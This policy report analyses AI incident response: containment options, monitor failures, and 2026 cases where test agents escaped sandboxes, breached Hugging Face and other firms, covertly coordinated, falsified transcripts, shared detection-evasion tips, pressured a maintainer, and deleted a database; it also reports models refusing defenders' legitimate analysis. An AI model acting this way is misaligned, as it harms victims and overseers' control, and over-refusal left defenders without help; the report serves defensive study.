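Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of resilience. The first is hardening that keeps containment possible no matter how capable a system becomes. The second makes shutdowns survivable, so that leaders are willing to order them.

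The second kind can add a good deal to the value of response. In the illustration, halving the damage from a shutdown to $50 billion would cut the average annual cost of false alarms to $0.5 billion and of real shutdowns to $1 billion. The capacity would then be worth $2.5 billion a year, up from $1 billion. Officials would also have reason to act when they were only 25% sure, which would stop some incidents earlier. But this lower threshold would produce more false alarms, which would offset some of the gain.

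Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is more politically tractable than slowing AI development. This is plausible for food reserves and for automatic circuit breakers, which other industries already use, but less convincing for his more ambitious proposals. Hardware-enforced human authorisation for robots would need manufacturers around the world to cooperate. He wants experts to list every condition that keeps containment possible, but says it is unclear which organisations could manage such a large project. He also concedes that regulating technologies such as genetic engineering would be politically harder, and that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The less ambitious measures are therefore probably easier to enact than a slowdown, but they may not be the ones that would stop a highly capable system.

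He argues that resilience would also deter hostile systems, but that depends on what a system expects to happen if it waits. In another invented example, better defences cut a system's chance of a successful takeover from 30% to 10%. A system that expects a 20% chance of achieving its goals by cooperating would now have reason to hold back, but one that expects its developer to delete it next month would still try, because a 10% chance is better than none.

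*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes another reason for a system not to wait. A misaligned system that helps build its successor must find a way to secretly pass on its own goals. If it can't, fleeing may be its best option. Deterrence also assumes that the system knows about the defences and believes people will use them. It would do little against crude agents that never weigh their chances, and it might lead a more careful system to stay hidden for longer. The argument for deterrence is entirely theoretical, so it would be unwise to count on it when deciding how much the capacity is worth.

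### Last resorts on a global scale

Local measures may not be enough if a rogue system has spread around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

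The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the computers, and people would need the grid to continue fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

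A second option is to shut down the internet. One way is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so it could take about a day for most lookups to fail. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Another way is to interfere with the system that routes traffic between networks. This would require controlling nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States.

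Responders could also physically disconnect the internet. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt well over half of all traffic. The rest could take other routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and responders would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

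The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across networks and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would track the system down and delete it. To compete with its target, a hunter might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too. However, its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

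He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a globally distributed rogue AI, which makes prevention paramount. He also concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis could make better options available, including rapid local and national responses. His study is good evidence that responders could contain few incidents that have already spread worldwide, but it doesn't show how many they could stop earlier, because it deliberately leaves out measures such as cutting power to a single data centre. If anything, it suggests putting most of the response effort into catching incidents while they are still local.

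### What the Robot Insurgency exercise found

Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour discussion among 11 to 14 people acting as presidential advisers. Of the 50 places, 17 went to current or former government officials and the rest to researchers from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first round, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. By the second round, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

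The participants' choices in the first round depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further, which would have been hard to combine with deterring China. The premium calculation omits a kind of false alarm in which responders blame the wrong culprit, which could start a war.

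Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also found large gaps in the government's ability to respond. In every run they wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They had no detailed list of infrastructure to disconnect. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, but noted that most such people work for private companies. They also asked for backup systems for services such as finance and health care, and for a channel to Beijing set up in advance. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, participants couldn't agree whether to encourage civilians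 to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second round.

The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would find missing in a crisis, but not of how likely such a crisis is, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread. It also didn't test whether the capabilities participants asked for would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest that future exercises might give participants the ability to identify an attacker quickly. Comparing their decisions with those of earlier groups would give a better idea of what that ability is worth.

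### Benefits against other threats

Much of this capacity would also be useful against human attackers. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants thought AI could lower the cost of sophisticated cyberattacks, even if AI agents could work alone only for short periods. They also expected AI to make attacks harder to attribute, the same problem that divided the players in RAND's exercise.

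*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about more capable AI. If people could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, they would also be protected against one that obeyed a terrorist or a rogue state. Alignment alone wouldn't provide this protection, since it could make the system follow a criminal's instructions more reliably.

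If, in the illustration, the same capacity also prevented $1 billion a year in ordinary cyber damage, its value would double to $2 billion. This extra benefit doesn't depend on how fast a rogue AI would be, so it should count even for someone who expects only fast scenarios. But planners should include only savings that existing security spending wouldn't have achieved. If a measure is worth its full cost for ordinary security, the security budget can pay for it, and the money for AI risk can go to prevention.

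In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can give a country an economic advantage. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory that "normal accidents" are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents as companies connect them to systems that are already complex. He describes four futures, ranging from one where AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one where the reverse is true, but none includes human extinction.

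In the two middle futures, benefits and costs are nearly equal, so even a small difference in costs matters. Jackson shows with notional figures that a country with 5% lower AI costs could overtake one that acquired advanced AI first. For example, if AI brought two countries $100 billion a year each, and accidents and disruption cost the leader $98 billion, the leader would gain $2 billion. A more resilient country with 5% lower costs would gain $6.9 billion. If the leader's costs rose to $102 billion, it would lose $2 billion a year, while the more resilient country would still gain $3.1 billion.

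Jackson also describes resilience as insurance for countries that aren't trying to build advanced AI, because accidents elsewhere could still hurt them. His argument gives governments a reason to invest even if they doubt that loss of control will happen. But a 5% difference would matter much less if AI's costs turned out to be small, and the resilience measures would be worthwhile only if they cost less than they saved. He is also concerned with harms such as unrest over lost jobs, and spending to address those would do little to contain a rogue AI.

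### Where the comparison with insurance fails

Insurance usually pays more when the loss is larger, but response capacity may help least with the largest losses. The systems that could do the most harm are likely to be the hardest to contain, and some researchers believe that no one could contain a superintelligence. Using the average loss can therefore overstate what response capacity is worth. Suppose nine in ten incidents threaten a loss of $100 billion and the tenth threatens $4.1 trillion. The average is still $500 billion. But if responders contain 40% of all incidents, all of them smaller ones, they save an average of $0.8 billion a year, which is a fifth of the original estimate and less than the cost of false alarms. The calculation should use the loss from incidents that responders could contain.

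Response capacity, like an insurer's money, should also be kept safe from the disaster it covers, but responders to a rogue AI may depend on systems it has attacked. Participants in one run of RAND's exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another secure way to talk to companies and allies. Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit breakers disconnect systems by default if anyone tampers with them. Backup generators can keep hospitals open during a shutdown, but they can also keep a rogue AI running if they supply its data centre.

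Finally, unlike an insurance payout, which is governed by a contract, a response depends on someone's decision, and that person may be mistaken or may misuse the power. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Smaller companies may suffer most, because many are likely to rely on the same few models. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use the proposed law to stop an incident immediately, and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways. That is a prediction, and the bill does require officials' orders to be proportionate. But if he is right, the capacity would contain few incidents and still produce false alarms.

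An October 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that American state governors could abuse emergency powers during an AI scare. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include AI, and let a governor suspend regulations or seize private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Voters in Pennsylvania limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. These limits came only after governors had used the powers, and the Cato Institute wants legislatures to set the rules for AI in advance. It proposes four reforms:

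- Governors should need objective evidence to declare an AI emergency, possibly from technical experts independent of the company involved.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- It should expire after a fixed time, and any renewal should require a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

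The last three would do little to slow an urgent response, but the first could delay it because independent experts need time to investigate. In the original illustration, suppose stricter evidence requirements halved the chance of a false alarm, saving $0.5 billion a year. If the delay also cut the share of incidents that responders could contain from 40% to 30%, it would cost $1 billion. The Cato Institute says its reforms would still let a governor act in the first hours of a real crisis. One way to ensure this would be to allow limited measures at once and require independent evidence to continue them. That would work for isolating a data centre, but it would offer less protection against a mistaken shutdown of the power grid, which could do much of its damage before the experts reported.

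## How detection and response performed in the 2026 incidents

The value of response capacity depends on the share of incidents that responders could contain in time, and until 2026 planners had few real cases from which to estimate that share. That year AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into several organisations' computers, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. For each case, it helps to know when the agents started, when someone noticed, when someone traced their origin, and when the people affected found out. None of these cases ended in loss of control, so they are better evidence of how quickly defenders react than of how defenders would fare against a system trying to take over.

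### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organisation METR. The investigation concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

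The agents first acted against Hugging Face early on Thursday 9 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first leak of confidential data from a Hugging Face server to early on Saturday 11 July. Over that weekend the agents collected passwords and keys, entered the company's private network and copied internal source code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses a language model to sort its security alerts. Its security team cut off network access, and the agents' last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after the first leak.

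The defenders may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs had ended, but could not establish why so many runs ended at the same time.

OpenAI took much longer to realise what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents of unknown origin. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research computers, and on 20 July staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI realised in this exchange that both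 companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the breach. On 26 June agents took control of an internal server that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity, and responders discovered only after this that agents had administrator access. They took the server offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

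Responders also moved slowly compared with the agents after the 19 July alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of one of the machines running the test environment. These agents were still working on their test, and one solved its challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. A system trying to survive might have used the monitoring credentials to keep responders from finding it.

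Finding every copy took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another version still running on computers it controlled, and shut that version down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

This account of the response comes from OpenAI itself. The company says it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the independent investigation that METR published had a narrower scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at a short period around the attack. Wijk and colleagues state that their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the later intrusion into its systems. Their evidence is therefore much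 stronger on what the agents did than on how well OpenAI responded.

### Other incidents during tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contained its own incident much faster once it noticed. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

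The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the agents days earlier.

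Anthropic discovered its incidents only by reviewing old transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found all three by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. Meta and Google have also disclosed test incidents.

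In June, agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The company responsible learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Late notification is a separate problem from slow detection, because a victim that has not noticed an intrusion cannot replace its passwords or check for damage until someone tells it.

In a more recent case, detection came too late to help. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how an AI hacking tool got out of a security researcher's test environment and into the systems of WorkOS, an American software company. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. By the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use on 30 October, the tool had finished copying customers' contact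 details and parts of their correspondence. WorkOS learned the source of the attack when the researcher came forward.

### How much time defenders needed

| Incident | Start | Detected | Source identified | Those affected told | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 27 June (1 day) | 27 June | 6 July (the software's maker) | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
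| Hugging Face | 9–11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face (2–4 days); 19 July at OpenAI (8–10 days) | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face cut access; many runs had already ended |
| Anthropic's tests | April (earliest) | 23–24 July (about 3 months) | 23–24 July | 27 July | Anthropic suspended testing on 23 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | 28 July | By 4 August | AISI ended all runs; a person refused the code |
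| Medicare portal | June | August (1–3 months) | – | 10 September | – |
| WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October (5 days) | When the researcher came forward | – | Nothing; the copying was complete |

If each of these six agents had needed a day to do irreversible harm, defenders would have stopped none of them in time. If the harm had taken a week, they would have been in time for Hugging Face, AISI and WorkOS. Two weeks would also have been enough for OpenAI's package server, and four months would have been enough for all six. These comparisons use the date defenders stopped each agent, or the date they noticed it if the stop date is unclear.

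The table cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed, so the four-month result is less reassuring than it looks. The one-day result is more informative. Even organisations that specialise in AI or security did not stop agents on the day the agents started, so in a scenario that unfolds over hours, the chance of escape, g, would have been close to 1.

Some failures happen too quickly for a response team to intervene. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* reports that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental software firm, in what the firm's founder says was nine seconds. Stricter limits on what the agent could delete would have prevented the loss, and a backup it could not reach would have made recovery easier.

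Better monitoring could make a large difference in scenarios that take days, because noticing the agents usually took longer than stopping them. AISI needed three days to notice and an hour to act. Hugging Face says an urgent alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is extending its use of AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

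That claim comes from testing a system on an incident whose details were already known, which is easier than catching a new one. The agents also tried to disguise their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, though small, falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. If future agents managed to change those logs, the new monitoring would be much less useful.

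In the OpenAI case, the first alert in June came within a day, but the server stayed online for eight more days because responders did not understand how serious the activity was. Spending more on monitoring would have helped little there without clearer rules about when to stop a test.

### Why these cases may mislead

There are probably many more incidents than these six. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, a Romanian news report, cites a tracking site that attributes dozens of unintended cyberattacks to AI systems in 2026. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and might have remained so if OpenAI had not published its own. Undetected incidents would raise the average delay by an unknown amount.

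The cases are also not all independent. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that one contractor, Irregular, was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta when some of its simulated networks turned out to have real internet connections. Several companies' incidents may therefore reflect one contractor's mistake, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence. The first two rows of the table also describe two stages of one sequence of events at OpenAI.

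Most of the agents do not seem to have been trying to escape or survive. Mexico Business News reports that Anthropic's three models mistakenly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the software that scored them. A system trying to stay hidden would probably take longer to find.

SiliconANGLE, drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI's agents posted messages on a public website called DSeWiki, some of which gave tips on avoiding detection. When a moderator began deleting the messages in June, the agents created backup pages. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left behind. This does not prove that the agents were trying to preserve themselves, since the backups and stored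 keys were useful for their tasks. But responders still face the problem Gruetzemacher describes, that cutting a system off does not remove what it has left elsewhere.

The test conditions may also have made the defenders' results worse than they would be in ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access. OpenAI reports that its production setup, including its standard instructions to the model, could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and concerns how often incidents begin, not how quickly people would notice them. An investigator writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If more capable systems hide better, the delays for them will be longer than those in the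 table.

### When AI assistants refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face's disclosure about its breach broadly confirms some accounts that an AI assistant refused to help the company defend itself. The company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant giving an AI model large amounts of the attackers' commands and code. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

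Milner and Weinberger, who work for a security firm, write in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that the refusal came when speed mattered most. Hugging Face does not claim this in its disclosure, nor does it say that the refusal delayed it in cutting off the agents. The blocked requests were for reconstructing the attack, and the AI tools that first detected it had worked.

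Even so, the refusal shows that a team may be unable to use the models it subscribes to in an emergency, so counting those subscriptions can overstate the value of its response capacity. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, companies choose and check a model they can run on their own machines. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company. Milner and Weinberger add that the supporting software needs checking in advance. A hospital or water company may lack the hardware and staff for this, so somebody might have to provide a shared service or arrange access for verified defenders.

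The filters exist to prevent misuse, so in this case a preventive measure weakened a response. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against having filters. Having an independent model ready also helps when the attacking model is unidentified. When Hugging Face started its analysis, it did not know which model was attacking it, so it could not rule out that it was asking that same model for help.

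### How the pauses turned response into prevention

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped more than the agents that had caused trouble. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It is restoring work case by case, under tighter restrictions. Anthropic suspended its tests on 23 July, before it had found all three of its own incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes longer-lasting measures, including a halt to external cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises.

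A pause of this kind is a response to one incident, but it also lowers c, the chance that another begins. This effect is missing from the model of fast and slow scenarios, where response spending does nothing about fast incidents. If a company notices a small, slow incident and fixes its cause, the same fix might prevent a fast incident later. Money spent on detection would then help in both scenarios, as prevention does.

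Investigating small incidents helps more when they are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigating one incident leads to fixes that halve the rate of further incidents for two years. Over those two years, a company that would otherwise have three incidents a year avoids three, while one that would have an incident every ten years avoids 0.1 on average. The fixes help with the most dangerous systems only if those systems would have failed for the same reasons.

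The investigations did find that giving agents tasks they could not complete may have been a cause of several incidents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its intended limits. Removing such tasks should lower c with little effort, but it would not be a complete solution, because some of AISI's agents also broke the limits when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

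Stopping work prevents little if people restart it before they understand what went wrong. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes its responders had found, but the agents found another within about a day after testing resumed. The responders had treated the incident mainly as a compromised server, and the leaders in charge did not yet understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

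Pauses also apply only to the organisations that adopt them. In October, months after the leading companies had suspended their tests, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the website of Epoch AI, which publishes a difficult mathematics test. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language article based on other outlets' reporting, says Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the switch and got back to the real one.

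## Whether readiness to respond weakens the will to prevent

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show how responding to one incident can lead to more prevention. But if people believe that someone can contain a rogue AI, they may put less effort into preventing one. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because they are protected from the consequences. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so takes less trouble to secure the premises overnight.

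Response capacity could weaken prevention in three ways. Developers could take less care because an incident would harm them less. Voters could feel safe and stop demanding limits on AI. And governments could shift money and attention from prevention to response. The earlier calculations don't capture all of this, because they assume one planner chooses both kinds of spending. In practice, developers choose their own level of care, and they can change it once they see what the government has built.

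### A developer that chooses its own level of care

In an illustration with invented numbers, a developer spends x units on care, which makes the chance of an incident 1/(1 + x). If the incident escapes containment, which happens with probability g, the developer loses 100 units. It therefore wants to minimise

x + 100g/(1 + x)

The developer adds care as long as another unit reduces expected loss by more than one unit. At care level x, a small increase in care reduces expected loss by 100g/(1 + x)² per unit, so the developer stops when (1 + x)² equals 100g. With no response capacity, g is 1 and the developer chooses x = 9. If responders cut g to 0.25, the developer chooses x = 4.

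| Case | Care (x) | Chance of an incident | True chance of escape | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response capacity | 9 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Response works as the developer believes | 4 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Response is much weaker than the developer believes | 4 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| The scenario is fast, so response fails | 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Response works and the law keeps care at 9 | 9 | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |

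*Illustration with invented numbers.*

In the second row, incidents are twice as likely as before but the total risk has halved, so moral hazard has only reduced the benefit of response. In the third row, the developer still believes that g is 0.25, but it is 0.8, and the total risk is higher than it would have been with no response capacity. In a fast scenario, the total risk is twice what it would have been with no response capacity. Response was supposed to stop three incidents in four, and it has to stop more than half of them to leave people safer than they were without it.

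How much of the benefit disappears depends on how the cost of care rises. In the table, each further halving of the chance of an incident costs more than the last. If every halving cost the same, the developer would let incidents become four times as likely when g fell to a quarter, and the total risk would not change. The developer adds care until the next unit would cost more than the loss it prevents. If each unit removes the same proportion of the remaining expected loss, the developer always stops at the same remaining loss, however good the responders are. Overrating the response would then be even more dangerous. If the developer believed g was 0.25 when it was actually 0.8, the total risk would more than triple.

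Accurate beliefs do not remove the problem entirely. Suppose that half of all incidents are fast, that responders cut the chance of escape to 10% in the slow ones but cannot stop the fast ones, and that the developer knows this. The overall chance that an incident leads to escape, g, is then 55%, so the developer reduces its care from 9 to about 6.4, and the chance of an incident rises from 10% to about 13.5%. The total risk of escape falls from 10% to about 7.4%, but the risk from fast incidents rises from 5% to about 6.7%. If a fast escape does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a slow one, society is worse off on average. The developer might not care about this difference in harm, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

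The danger therefore arises mainly when people overrate their ability to respond or when incidents unfold quickly. If response is reliable and most incidents are slow, readiness is worth some loss of care in prevention.

### Whether protection makes people careless

Car insurance offers some evidence that protecting people from the consequences of risk makes them less careful. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites an estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. The link is particularly strong for no-fault insurance, under which drivers need not fear a lawsuit for causing an accident. Seat belts also protect people from the consequences of a crash, but researchers have found no evidence that seat-belt laws lead to riskier driving.

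One plausible explanation is that a driver with a seat belt still pays for the damage. The same could apply to AI developers. Suppose that in the example above any incident costs the developer 75 units in fines and lost business, even if responders contain it. With g at 25%, the developer expects to lose 75 + 25 = 100 units per incident, the same as without response capacity. It goes back to a care level of 9, and the total risk falls to 2.5%. An emergency shutdown that costs the developer its revenue is therefore less likely to encourage carelessness than a public rescue that costs it nothing.

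Expecting a rescue can encourage risk-taking in politics too. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* cites studies suggesting that humanitarian intervention leads rebel groups to expect foreign help in future, so that they take greater risks and more people die overall. A laboratory that counted on the government to deal with its rogue agents would be in a similar position, though a company has much more to lose from a public failure than a rebel group already at war.

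Developers may also take too little care even before anyone builds response capacity, because much of the harm they risk would fall on other people. In the example, if an escape caused a loss of 400 units to society but only 100 to the developer, the best care level for society would be 19, while the developer would choose 9. Moral hazard would then widen an existing gap, and requiring more care would be worthwhile with or without good responders.

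### Rivals who must act together

Prevention also depends on cooperation. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm investing heavily in reducing risk can fall behind rivals that put speed first. Governments face a similar problem if they doubt that other countries will adopt comparable safety measures.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied this pressure by having pairs of participants race to develop an imaginary AI. The unsafe option was faster and paid better, but it carried a private risk for the player who chose it. Participants often chose it in every version of the game, including the one in which that risk could reach 90%. If people race even when they could easily lose everything, reassurance from a response team may not change their behaviour much. A laboratory's directors face the same temptation, though they might behave differently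 from participants in a simplified game.

Public-goods games with a threshold, such as the climate experiments that Mengesha cites, are another way to study cooperation. In these games, a group avoids a shared disaster only if its members together contribute enough. Contributions can collapse when nobody knows how much is enough, but with a known threshold, each member can have a strong reason to contribute its share. In an example with invented numbers, ten companies have 40 units each. If they give a total of 200 units to prevention, they are safe. If they give less, there is a 90% chance that all of them lose whatever they have kept. When each gives 20, each keeps 20. If one company gave nothing, it would have only a 10% chance of keeping its 40 units, which is worth 4 units on average.

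Now suppose the target could be anywhere from 0 to 400 units. If all ten companies give 20, each can expect to keep about 11. If one gives nothing while the others still give 20, it can expect to keep about 20. One company's share no longer decides whether the group is safe, so each company is much more tempted to hold back.

Confidence in response could have a similar effect even when everyone knows the target. If the companies believe that responders would cut the chance of disaster from 90% to 40%, a company that pays nothing can expect to keep 24 units, which is more than the 20 it keeps by paying. They all do better by not paying if they are right about the responders, but each can expect to keep only 4 units if the chance is still 90%. As with the single developer, failing to cooperate does the most harm when people overrate the response.

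Cherry et al. tested whether having a fallback option weakens prevention in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*. Participants played a game in which a group had to avoid climate damage. They could contribute to cutting emissions, and could also use solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. A player who expects someone else to use geoengineering could reasonably do less to cut emissions, or do more so that nobody needs to use it. The experiment found no evidence of moral hazard, which here means doing less to cut emissions because geoengineering is available.

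The second motive could also exist for AI. Some of the last resorts Vermeer examined, such as cutting undersea cables or setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, would badly hurt countries that had no part in the incident. A government that thinks a rival might use them has its own reason to support prevention. It would not have that reason if the response were inexpensive, local and painless, so this motive is weakest for the response measures most people would prefer.

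### Whether a fallback makes the public complacent

Researchers have studied public complacency mainly in connection with climate change. The parallel with AI is fairly close. Cutting emissions prevents warming, while solar geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal deal with it afterwards. People who hear about a remedy may feel less need for prevention, or they may conclude that the problem must be serious if scientists are considering it. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with support for cutting emissions falling in some experiments, rising in some and staying the same in others.

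The clearest evidence for complacency comes from Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*. They surveyed 984 American adults online and told some of them about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about certain methods indirectly lowered support for policies to cut emissions, because it made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported those policies less.

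Later experiments on solar geoengineering mostly found little moral hazard. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* describes an experiment with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. It measured donations to climate charities and clicks on links to petitions, as well as stated support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce personal emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no statistically significant moral hazard effect. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter, also supported the conclusion that there was none.

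Merk and Wagner used Facebook to reach a much larger group of about 340,000 people. They tested whether messages that mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon dioxide removal changed users' willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The messages mostly made no difference, except when they used extreme messengers or framings.

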